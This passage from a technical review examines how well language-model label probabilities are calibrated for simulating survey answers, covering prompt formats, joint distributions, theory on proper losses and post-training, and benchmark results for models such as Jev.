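Ren and colleagues found a small difference in AUC between a model trained to write its answer, scored by its label probabilities (0.950), and a model trained as a typed decision model (0.972). An average of three typed models reached 0.974, but its lead over the label readout was not statistically significant. In a comparison by Ibrahim and Zaki, the best open system for annotating social-science texts was a 4-billion-parameter language model with no extra training, whose answers were read from the probabilities of its option letters.

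These comparisons cover open models and mostly measure accuracy or ranking, so they do not settle whether Jev's training improves its probabilities. They do suggest that the underlying model and its training matter more than the component that produces the numbers. Duan and colleagues' results on a benchmark of 36 datasets are a further hint of this. Their SII-Decision-27B, an open language model trained to answer through its first-token label probabilities, scored 79.2%, against 78.4% for Jev. SII-Decision-27B's base model scored 73.8% when it wrote its answers without reasoning first, and 79.5% when it reasoned at length.

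## Putting earlier answers into the prompt

Researchers condition a model's probabilities on earlier answers by writing those answers into the prompt, but there is no standard way to do this.

### Prompt formats

The simplest format is a list of facts. Cruz and colleagues begin their prompt by explaining that the data describe a respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents. They then list facts about the person in short bullets, such as gender (male) and age (50). Finally, they ask for the person's total income over the past 12 months and offer two options, below or above $50,000. They chose this layout because earlier studies of turning table rows into text had found that it worked best.

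A transcript includes the earlier questions as well as their answers. Huang, Li and Shao (2026) use one in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*. Their prompt starts with a profile giving the respondent's country, gender, age band, education and type of area. It then gives a response scale, from 1 for "very much like me" to 6 for "not like me at all", and an instruction to answer as the same respondent throughout. The earlier questions and answers follow, and the new question comes last.

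A third format is a first-person backstory. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested whether prompts could move a model towards a particular group's views. One of their prompts opens with a notice that questions will follow a short description of someone's political affiliation. The description is a single sentence in which the writer claims to be a Democrat. Longer backstories combine several such sentences.

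Wu and Xiao send Jev the state as a structured record. It names the panel and the survey wave, and its field for known answers contains the savings-account question, the question's code and the response "Yes, have this". In a separate instruction, they describe a respondent drawn at random from that population who gave all the known answers, and ask which response this person gave to the retirement question. They tell the model to predict the recorded choice, even if another answer would be more correct or more socially desirable.

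These formats keep different amounts of information. A backstory or a list of facts usually leaves out the options the person didn't choose, which can affect what an answer means. For example, "a fair amount" is a weaker answer if "a great deal" was also an option. A transcript can include these options, but this makes the prompt longer.

### Naming the population and the date

A conventional statistical model's training data, such as US census records from 2018, determines which population its probabilities describe. A language model is trained on text about many countries and decades, and its probabilities can't in general be calibrated for all of them at once, so the prompt has to specify the population.

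Leaving the population out of the prompt is reasonable if the aim is to find out whose views a model reproduces by default, which is why Santurkar and colleagues use prompts without context. It doesn't test calibration, because the prompt doesn't specify a population whose answers the model's probabilities should match.

The date matters for the same reason. Wu and Xiao include a question about whether race relations in the United States are generally good. The panel answered it in January and February 2019, and might have answered quite differently in the summer of 2020. Wu and Xiao's standard request identifies the period only by the name of the wave. For one question that Jev had forecast badly, they added the exact field dates and an instruction to predict answers from that period, but the forecast remained poor.

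The description should also match the records used for scoring. Wu and Xiao score only people who chose one of the two listed options on every question involved, which excludes anyone who refused to answer. Naming the survey has a drawback, because its results are public and the model may have seen them in training. To check for this, Wu and Xiao replaced the survey names and question codes with neutral labels. The wording of the questions was still recognisable, so the check could not rule out that Jev was recalling published results.

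### Recorded and generated answers

An earlier answer in the prompt can be a recorded answer, which a real respondent gave, or a generated answer, which the model supplied. Researchers can use recorded answers to fill gaps in a real person's questionnaire and generated answers to build artificial respondents from scratch.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) contrasts two studies that differ in whether the prompt includes a person's answers to other questions. In the first, Argyle and colleagues took 12 questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies and had GPT-3 predict each person's answer to one question from that person's recorded answers to the other 11. The correlations between pairs of predicted answers were comparable to those in the survey.

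The second is their own. They start with a blank questionnaire of 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey. For each question, they draw an answer at random from the model's distribution over the options and add it to a summary in the prompt before asking the next question. They generated 100,000 questionnaires per model, then trained a classifier to tell them from real census records. It was right more than 97% of the time for every model. With equal numbers of generated and real questionnaires, 97% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 2 × 0.97 − 1 = 0.94 between the two distributions.

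Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment with the election survey and Argyle's interview-style prompt. So a method that predicts missing answers well may not generate realistic people. But the comparison is imperfect, because they generated questionnaires only with open models from 2023 or earlier, not with GPT-3. Those models were already poor at single questions. They gave nearly equal probabilities to every answer once the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, so their questionnaires would have been unrealistic even if errors hadn't carried over from one answer to the next.

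Errors carry forward when the model generates the earlier answers. If the prompt contains only recorded answers, a bad forecast for one question has no effect on the next, because the researcher replaces it with the person's actual answer. A generated answer stays in the prompt, and every later probability depends on it. Suppose that at each of 25 questions the model gives a 2% probability to some answer that nobody with the same earlier answers would give. Then about 40% of the generated questionnaires ($1 - 0.98^{25}$) will contain at least one such answer. After the first one, the prompt describes a person unlike anyone in the population, so no survey records show what the next answer should be.

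In a related setting, Duan and colleagues used Jev to choose each action in a test of multi-step tool use, and small mistakes accumulated over long interactions, so fewer tasks succeeded. In surveys, training can add to this problem. The model that Huang and colleagues trained on complete questionnaires was given only recorded answers during training, but had to use its own earlier answers when generating new respondents.

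### The chain rule and a worked example

The chain rule builds the probability of a whole set of answers out of conditional probabilities:

$$P(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_m) = P(a_1)\,P(a_2 \mid a_1)\,P(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2)\cdots P(a_m \mid a_1, \dots, a_{m-1})$$

It holds exactly for any joint distribution, with the questions in any order, though a model's own probabilities may not agree across orders.

Suppose question A asks about a savings account and question B about a retirement account. A model gives $P(A=\text{yes}) = 0.6$. The probability it gives for "yes" to B is 0.7 when the prompt includes "yes" to A, and 0.4 when the prompt includes "no" to A. Multiplying the probability of each answer to A by the conditional probability of each answer to B produces the four cells of the joint distribution.

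| | B = yes | B = no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = yes | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.60 |
| A = no | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The first column adds up to 0.58, which is the share answering yes to B. The strength of the link between the two answers can be expressed as an odds ratio, which multiplies the two cells where the answers agree and divides by the product of the two where they differ:

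$$\text{OR} = \frac{0.42 \times 0.24}{0.18 \times 0.16} = 3.5$$

Equivalently, the odds of having a retirement account are 0.7/0.3 for people with savings and 0.4/0.6 for people without, and the first is 3.5 times the second. An odds ratio of 1 means the answers are independent, and a value below 1 means that people who say yes to one question are less likely to say yes to the other. In the 2019 panel data, the odds ratio for savings and retirement accounts was 4.8.

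The odds ratio doesn't depend on how many people say yes to A. Suppose the true share is 0.6, but the model estimates 0.8 and gets both conditional probabilities right. The cells become 0.56, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.12. The odds ratio is still 3.5, but the share saying yes to B rises from 0.58 to 0.64. The 20-point error in A causes a 6-point error in B, because the two conditional probabilities are 0.3 apart and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The more strongly B depends on A, the more of the error carries over to B. A model can also get both shares right and the odds ratio wrong, so researchers need to check them separately.

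### Three rules for completing a questionnaire

A third question, C, introduces a choice about which answers to include in each prompt. Let $s(a)$ be the share giving answer $a$ to the first question, $u$ the model's distribution for a question with no earlier answers in the prompt, and $q$ its distribution with the answers shown after the bar. Independent completion ignores all earlier answers:

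$$J_{\text{ind}}(a,b,c) = s(a)\,u(b)\,u(c)$$

Another rule, which Wu and Xiao call separate completion, conditions each later answer on the first answer only:

$$J_{\text{first}}(a,b,c) = s(a)\,q(b \mid a)\,q(c \mid a)$$

Sequential completion follows the chain rule and includes every earlier answer:

$$J_{\text{seq}}(a,b,c) = s(a)\,q(b \mid a)\,q(c \mid a,b)$$

The starting share $s(a)$ can come from the model or from a survey. Wu and Xiao take it from half of the respondents and score the results on the other half, so all the rules start from the same real shares.

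Conditioning only on the first answer assumes that B and C are independent among people who gave the same answer to A. In the example, suppose that people with savings say yes to C with probability 0.8 if they said yes to B and 0.2 if they said no. Then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of people with savings say yes to C. Sequential completion gives three yeses a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336. Conditioning only on A gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.62 = 0.260, if the model's probability for C given A is the correct 0.62.

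The assumption can fail badly in real data even if every probability is correct. In the 2019 panel, 28.0% had both credit-card debt and a car loan. Wu and Xiao divided the panel by whether people owned investments and calculated how many would have both debts if the two were independent within each group. Using the survey's own frequencies, they got 21.2%, almost the same as the 21.1% they got by ignoring investments. Sequential completion avoids this assumption but needs an additional conditional probability from the model. If that probability is wrong, the joint distribution can be less accurate than before. Results were mixed in Wu and Xiao's three cases.

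With a few questions, a researcher can calculate the joint distribution without sampling answers. Three yes/no questions, A, B and C, have eight possible answer paths. Sequential completion needs one prompt for A, two for B (one after each answer to A) and four for C. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives eight numbers that sum to one. The probability of any event, such as yes to both B and C, is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that contain it. If the researcher instead sampled 1,000 virtual respondents, an estimated share of 28% would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

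Enumeration removes this sampling noise but not the variation between identical calls to the model. Wu and Xiao sent each request three times and averaged the results. The highest and lowest of the three probabilities typically differed by 2 percentage points, and by 7 at most.

The number of prompts roughly doubles with each added question. For $m$ yes/no questions it is $2^m - 1$, which is 7 for three questions, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. If the prompts also describe each person's background, every profile needs its own full set. This is why studies of long questionnaires draw answers at random.

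### Evidence, instruction or persona

Writing an answer into the prompt does not ensure that the model treats it as evidence about the respondent. If the model did, changing the answer would shift its forecast by as much as real people who gave those answers differ. In the worked example, changing the answer to A from "no" to "yes" should raise the probability of "yes" to B from 0.4 to 0.7. A model that treats the savings account as part of a character to play might go from 0.10 to 0.95, an odds ratio of 171, because a prudent saver should also have a retirement account.

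Some prompt formats make this more likely than others. Besides the backstory, Santurkar and colleagues used a prompt that tells the model to answer as if it considered itself a Democrat, which explicitly asks it to play a role. An instruction-tuned model may also take a first-person statement as the user's own opinion and agree with it or follow it as an instruction. Huang and colleagues ask for answers "as the same respondent", which could make the answers more consistent than those of real respondents. In Jenke and King's experiments, 23% of respondents changed their answer to the same question within one survey.

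If a transcript shows the earlier answer as the letter B, a model that tends to repeat letters will give B a higher probability on the next question, whatever the two questions are about. A researcher can check for this by reordering the earlier question's options so that the same answer has a different letter.

Wu and Xiao asked for a population frequency about as clearly as a prompt can. When they added to the prompt whether a man described himself as having traditional values, Jev's forecast on one question still shifted by about three times the real difference between men who did and men who didn't. The cause might have been a stereotype, a tendency to keep answers consistent or a wrong estimate of how strongly the answers are correlated, but they couldn't tell which from the probabilities alone.

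### Several questions in one request

An ordinary language model that writes ten answers in one reply conditions each answer on the earlier ones, because they remain in the text. A typed decision model such as Jev evaluates the questions in a request independently, so it has no answer to question A to condition on when it computes the distribution for question B.

Most open versions enforce this separation by building a separate prompt for each question, containing the state, the question and its options (*Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, 2026). The model in *GLiDE* (2026) pads these prompts to the same length and runs them together, which saves time, but each answer is still computed without the others. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested whether the other questions in a request affect an answer in 21 open models. For 19 of them, the answers stayed the same within a small tolerance, and the two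 exceptions came from the way those models process a batch. Even if the other questions affect an answer, this isn't conditioning, because the model receives at most those questions and not the respondent's answers to them.

Multiplying probabilities from the same request therefore amounts to independent completion. In the worked example, this gives 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.348 for yes to both questions instead of 0.42. In its *Introduction*, TypeSafe recommends splitting a complex judgment into separate questions and combining the results in code. This is safe for an average or a weighted sum, whose expected value depends only on the separate distributions, but not for the probability that two things are true of the same person.

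To get that probability, a researcher can send one request for each possible answer to A, with the answer written into the state. When questions have answers that constrain each other, *GLiDE* suggests instead merging them into one question whose options are the combinations of answers. Two yes/no questions produce four options, and seven produce 128, which is within Jev's limit of 255. A single call then gives a joint distribution, though with so many options the position effects that Munot found could distort it considerably.

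## Theoretical reasons to expect calibration or its failure

Pretraining never compares a model's probabilities with observed frequencies, but the quantity it minimizes does favour accurate probabilities.

### Log loss favours the true probability

Developers pretrain a model by lowering its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain prompt the next token is "yes" with true probability $p$ and "no" otherwise. If the model gives "yes" a probability of $r$, its expected loss and the derivative of that loss are

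$$L(r) = -p\ln r - (1-p)\ln(1-r), \qquad L'(r) = \frac{r-p}{r(1-r)}$$

The derivative is negative when $r$ is below $p$ and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is lowest at $r=p$. For $p=0.7$, the expected loss is 0.61 at $r=0.7$, 0.69 at $r=0.5$ and 1.39 at $r=0.99$. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is also proper, but absolute error is not, because for $p=0.7$ its expected value is lowest at $r=1$.

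The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, each predicted from the text before it. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore give every token its true probability given all the preceding text. It would also be calibrated within every group that a prompt can describe. No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, so the argument for calibration in real models needs a weaker condition.

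### When a low loss implies calibration

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition for calibration on yes/no outcomes. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its probabilities, such as changing every 0.7 to 0.6, lowers its expected loss. If the event happens in 60% of the cases where the model gives 0.7, changing 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the loss. If it happens in 70% of them, no replacement for 0.7 lowers the loss, because the loss is proper.

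Their main theorem covers models that are nearly calibrated. It considers only gradual adjustments to the model's probabilities, meaning those that change similar probabilities by similar amounts. It measures miscalibration by the smooth calibration error $s$, which is similar to ECE but doesn't use bins. If the best gradual adjustment would lower the squared loss by $G$, then $s^2 \le G \le 2s$. For example, if $G$ is 0.0001, $s$ is at most 0.01.

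The theorem assumes that the loss is an average over the whole population, not just the training sample. It also does not establish whether training produces a model that meets the condition. Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve by minimizing log loss, can fail to meet it. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, half the cases are "no", with a measurement $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are "yes", with $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability is 0.5 between −1 and 1, but the fitted curve rises steadily across that range because logistic regression cannot flatten the middle of its curve.

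A deep network can make such adjustments with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues find it plausible that training has already made the easy improvements. This argument is heuristic, but it fits the history of image classifiers, which developers used to train on small datasets until the training loss no longer reflected the loss on new images. Developers train many language models on most of their text only once, which keeps the training loss close to the loss on new text.

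### Answers that can be worded in many ways

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sorts all possible replies into classes by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall in the same class, and adds up the probabilities in each class. It proves that the model's probability for its top class is calibrated exactly when no adjustment that raises or lowers that whole class by an amount depending only on the class's probability can reduce the log loss.

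The rest of their explanation is partly conjecture. They assume that a base model has no easily learned improvement left on each kind of question separately, not just on average over the training text. They also argue that the adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers would split among the classes. They prove only a weaker result, that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities if it is given those predictions at each step.

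Label scoring satisfies the second condition automatically, because the answer is the next token. Written reasoning usually violates it, because a model can rarely predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size. Base models that reasoned in writing about mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the 50 sampled answers.

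### Why a calibrated model can make false statements

A model that has never seen someone's birthday can give each date a probability of 1/365. That is a sensible distribution, but a date drawn from it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, generalize this to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. They show that a pretrained model generates false statements of this kind at a rate of at least roughly

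$$\frac{\text{facts that appear exactly once in training}}{\text{training documents}} - \text{miscalibration}$$

The fraction is the Good-Turing estimate of the total probability of facts missing from the training text. The theorem assumes that documents are independent and error-free, that each contains at most one such fact, and that no unseen fact is far more probable than the average unseen fact. It also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt.

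*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to prompts and to replies of "I don't know". It also gives a short argument for why pretraining should leave little miscalibration. If multiplying every probability above some threshold by the same factor and then rescaling lowers the log loss, training has stopped too early. The argument covers only one threshold, so its conclusion is weaker than a low ECE.

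These results are less worrying for someone who reads the option distribution than for someone who relies on generated answers. A probability of 1/365 for each date accurately expresses uncertainty, and it becomes misleading only when a program draws a date from the distribution.

### Frequencies in text and in the world

Calibration in the sense of Kalai and Vempala means agreement with the frequencies in natural text. Suppose 60% of people have a retirement account, and those who have one are three times as likely to write about it as the others are to write about lacking one. The share of such statements that report an account is then

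$$\frac{0.6 \times 3}{0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1} = 0.82$$

Log loss on those statements is lowest at 0.82, even if every one of them is true.

Writers take ordinary events for granted and discuss unusual ones at length, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats Gordon and Van Durme's example that news stories mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. However, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some forms of the bias.

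Naming a survey in the prompt may help, because it points to a different kind of text. But web pages usually report survey results as percentages rather than individual answers. Training with log loss on such a page teaches a model to write "56%" in the right place, but does not ensure that it gives the label A a probability of 0.56. Lists of options followed by "Answer:" are probably more common in exams, where one option is correct, than in surveys.

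Some answer options also appear more often in training text than others. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* that numbers ending in 5 are more common there than numbers ending in 7, which could distort probabilities when the options are numbers.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory to fail on questions about popular misconceptions, because the correct answers differ from what people often write. Those repeated misconceptions could still be useful evidence for predicting survey answers about what people believe.

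### Small groups and rare combinations

An adjustment that depends only on the stated probability cannot improve the earlier forecast of 50% for two groups with true rates of 20% and 80%, but a model that can tell the groups apart can. Correcting an average error of $e$ in a group that makes up a share $w$ of the population lowers the expected squared loss by $we^2$. With two groups of equal size and errors of 0.3, the Brier score falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

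*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) uses this kind of gain to prove that a neural network with nearly the lowest loss possible for its size is multicalibrated, except at certain unlucky sizes. Having nearly the lowest loss is a much stronger condition than having no easy adjustments left, and nobody can confirm that a real training run meets it.

Even then, the guarantee weakens as groups shrink. Suppose no correction left after training would reduce squared loss by more than 0.0001. Then $we^2 \le 0.0001$, where $w$ is the group's share of the population and $e$ is the error within the group. This limits the error to 1.4 percentage points in a group that makes up half the population and 10 points in a group that makes up 1%. For a group of one person in 10,000, the limit is 100 points, so there is no guarantee.

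Each earlier answer in the prompt narrows the group of matching respondents. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 respondents give a combination of answers that nobody else in the sample gives. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 90% of further respondents will give a combination missing from the sample. Survey answers follow patterns, unlike arbitrary facts such as birthdays, so a model can still make reasonable forecasts for these people by generalizing from similar ones. But low log loss on common cases does little to ensure that the model generalizes well.

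### What post-training rewards

Instruction tuning often begins with training on example replies, where developers still minimize log loss. The loss remains proper, but the target becomes the distribution of good replies. If the people who write the examples always choose the most likely answer, the model learns to do the same.

Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, "yes" is correct with probability 0.7, and the model answers "yes" with probability $r$. The expected reward is

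$$0.7r + 0.3(1-r) = 0.3 + 0.4r$$

This is linear in $r$, so it is highest at $r=1$, and the reward does not keep the model at 0.7. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) therefore expect this kind of reward to produce overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues add that under such scoring, guessing always does at least as well as answering "I don't know".

In preference training, developers fit a reward $R$ to raters' choices between replies, and usually add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the resulting optimum:

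$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y \mid x)/\beta}$$

Suppose raters prefer "yes" to "no" 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, so training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of "yes" by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model already gave "yes" the right probability of 0.70, it ends up at 0.84 with $\beta=1$ and above 0.999 with $\beta=0.1$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and attributes the bias to this form of penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. Both the reward and the penalty affect the odds in the formula above. Options with equal rewards keep their original ratio,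 so the theory does not imply that every distribution will narrow.

### Rewards based on the Brier score

A reward can also be a proper scoring rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model write an answer and a confidence $q$, then subtract the squared error of $q$ from the usual reward of 1 or 0. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

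$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. Log loss would not guarantee this, because an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average.

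This reward trains the model to verbalize calibrated probabilities, but it still favours always giving the most likely answer. The probabilities obtained by label scoring on the same model could therefore remain overconfident.

Antunes and colleagues discuss a reward that works on the option distribution itself. The program draws option $a$ with the model's probability $p_a$ and pays $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option was right and 0 if not. With the reward held fixed during each update, the expected update is

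$$\sum_a p_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla\ln p_a = \sum_a (c_a-p_a)\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\sum_a (p_a-c_a)^2$$

On average, training thus moves the probabilities in a direction that lowers the Brier score. If 70% of respondents say yes and the model gives "yes" 0.9, drawing "yes" gives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and drawing "no" gives 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training lowers the probability of "yes" towards 0.7. When the right option is known, Antunes and colleagues prefer to minimize a proper loss directly, because it has the same optimum without the noise from drawing options.

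The calculation gives a population share only if $c_a$ records the answers of respondents drawn from that population. With an answer key, the same reward trains the model to report how often its answers are correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trains models to list several answers with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30, but it also scores each answer against a set of correct answers. TypeSafe calls Jev's training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. According to *Typed Decision Models*, it has not published the reward, so outsiders cannot tell whether Jev's probabilities are meant to match population shares or the chance that an answer is correct.

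### Predictions for each kind of test

The table gives the predictions for label scoring. Reward-trained models are those trained on rewards for correct or preferred answers.

| Test | Base models | Reward-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Close to calibrated if similar questions are common in training text | Overconfident |
| Odds stated in the prompt | No guarantee; word frequency may distort the probabilities | Too much probability on one option |
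| Census and health records | No guarantee, because such records are rare in text | Probabilities too close to 0 or 1 |
| Answer shares of surveyed groups | Too high for answers that people write about more | The same errors, with too much on the leading answer |
| Earlier answers in the prompt | Errors grow as the combination becomes rarer | The same, with overconfidence added |

The theory predicts that a model trained with a Brier-type reward will be calibrated on questions and outcomes like those in its training, but it predicts little about the model's calibration on others.

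Even a base model that is well calibrated on single questions is likely to give somewhat different joint distributions for two related questions depending on which is asked first. Asking A before B produces a different text from asking B before A, and only a model with the lowest possible loss on both texts would have to give the same joint distribution for each.

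## Tests with known answers or known odds

Researchers can test a model's probabilities without collecting survey data by asking questions that have an answer key, or by stating the odds in the prompt and checking whether the model reproduces them.

### Questions with an answer key

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that post-training made calibration worse, raising expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.007 to 0.074. According to *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, research on other models mostly finds that pretrained models can be reasonably well calibrated and that instruction tuning and training on human preferences tend to make them less so.

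Duan and colleagues compared recent models on their benchmark, JEVal, which draws on 36 datasets that include school and medical exams, contracts, long documents and questions about people's preferences. They measured calibration on 10,938 questions for 25 model configurations. The table gives Brier scores for eight of these configurations, on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Source of the probabilities | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
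|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Returned by the model | 78.4% | 0.053 | 0.287 |
| SII-Decision-27B | Label scoring | 79.2% | 0.015 | 0.279 |
| Kev-0.8b | Returned by the model | 49.6% | 0.043 | 0.617 |
| LAYA | Returned by the model | 26.3% | 0.249 | 0.833 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | Written as numbers | 80.9% | 0.116 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | Written as numbers | 73.8% | 0.170 | 0.446 |
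| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | Written as numbers | 79.5% | 0.101 | 0.319 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, with reasoning | Written as numbers | 80.4% | 0.078 | 0.316 |

Among the nine configurations that wrote their probabilities, ECE ranged from 0.078 for GLM-5.3-Flash to 0.253 for a small Qwen model. Jev and SII-Decision-27B had lower ECE than all nine, but some typed decision models, including LAYA, did not. Kev-0.8b had a lower ECE than Jev even though it answered only half the questions correctly and its Brier score was more than twice Jev's.

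SII-Decision-27B had the lowest ECE, though it was trained without correct answers or a reward for calibration. Duan and colleagues had the underlying Qwen model reason through each training question twice, then averaged the two resulting option distributions to form a target. If one line of reasoning ends at A and the other at B, the target is close to 50% for each. This probably teaches the model to be less confident on questions where its reasoning is unreliable. The same method gave a 4-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.084, so the result also depends on the quality of the reasoning.

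In JEVal, the language models had to write out a probability for every option, while Jev's probabilities were read out directly, so the comparison varies both the model and the elicitation method. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* removes the difference in method. It sent 37 datasets to Jev and applied label scoring to two instruction-tuned models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, on the same requests. On the 22 datasets that used Jev's Choice type, with about 280,000 answers in total, ECE was 0.028 for Jev, 0.063 for Qwen and 0.208 for Gemma. Jev's lead over Qwen came mainly from a few large multilingual datasets. When 33 datasets are weighted equally, including those with yes/no questions, the mean ECE is 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen.

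With label scoring, Qwen was about as well calibrated as Jev on a typical dataset, but on JEVal, where Qwen wrote out its probabilities, its ECE was three times Jev's. The two studies used different questions, but the size of the gap suggests that much of Jev's advantage on JEVal comes from the readout. Qwen's result also shows that instruction-tuned models can have fairly well-calibrated label probabilities, although Gemma's were badly overconfident. The label-scoring study did not test the base versions, so it cannot show how much calibration either model lost in post-training.

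Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets of Choice questions, meaning that its average probability for the top option exceeded its accuracy. The excess was usually small, with an ECE of at most 0.05 on 14 of the datasets, but it grew as accuracy fell. The worst case was the Emotion dataset, where Jev had an accuracy of 58.5% and an ECE of 0.279. Emotion takes its labels from hashtags, so even a careful reader cannot always recover them from the text. Survey questions resemble this dataset more than they resemble exams, because a respondent's profile rarely determines her answer.

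Jev's yes/no type, Noul, had different errors. On eight datasets with one yes/no question per request, the average probability of "yes" was 0.465 and the actual share was 0.518. Other requests asked about many labels at once, such as which of 28 emotions a comment expresses. For these, the average probability was 0.209, about five times the actual share of 0.041. Jev answers each question separately, so its calculation doesn't account for the fact that usually only one or two emotions apply. A "select all that apply" survey item could have the same problem.

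Better calibration does not always make it easier to decide which answers to trust. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García, 2026) tested Jev on 1,373 medical exam questions, and Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063 was the lowest in the comparison. Jev assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to 52.9% of its answers, and 93.4% of those were correct. But GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, was just as accurate when it answered a similar share of the questions. On 915 diagnostic cases, Jev's probabilities did little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.645, where 0.5 is chance. The correct option for 162 of the exam questions was "I don't know or cannot answer", and Jev chose it for only 10.5% of them.

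Memorized questions may account for some of the good results. Jev answered 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions in MMLU correctly, compared with 91.3% of the rest, even though it writes out no working. Qwen and Gemma did worse on the calculation questions than on the rest, as did Jev on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Moving the MMLU answers to different letters left Jev's accuracy unchanged, and hiding the questions cut it to 31.5%, so Jev had not simply memorized the letters or the sets of options. It may still have memorized questions together with their answers. High confidence is justified on memorized questions, but it is weak evidence of calibration on new ones.

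### Marbles, trees and random numbers

When the prompt states the odds, a researcher knows the right probability for each question and does not have to average over many questions. In one of Lovering and colleagues' prompts, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the text ends just before the colour of the marble he grabs. The probability of "red" should be 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

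Lovering and colleagues generated 165,000 marble prompts by varying the numbers, the colours, their order and the wording. Another 33,600 prompts were short stories, such as one in which lightning strikes a tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. In 4,500 more, the model had to pick a whole number at random from a stated range. The prompts had no answer labels. For each option, the researchers added up the probabilities of the word's common spellings, such as "red" and "Red". They also told the instruction-tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the prompt, so the models could not reasonably interpret the task as naming the more likely colour.

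They measured errors by the Wasserstein distance. When two options have all the probability, this distance is $\sqrt{2}$ times the error in either option's probability, so GPT-4o's average distance of 0.40 on the marbles means its probabilities were off by about 28 percentage points. Always giving 70% to the more numerous colour would produce an error of about 11 points, and picking probabilities at random would produce one of about 19. None of the twelve models did better than random picking on the marbles, and on the stories none did better than putting 100% on the more numerous option.

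The instruction-tuned models' distributions were mostly too concentrated, with about half the correct entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that post-training concentrates probability on one option. The prediction for base models is harder to check, because they put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, and Lovering and colleagues did not renormalize it. They found signs of the word-frequency effect that the theory allows for. The more the two numbers in a marble prompt differed in how often they appear in a large text collection, the further the base models' probabilities were from the correct ones.

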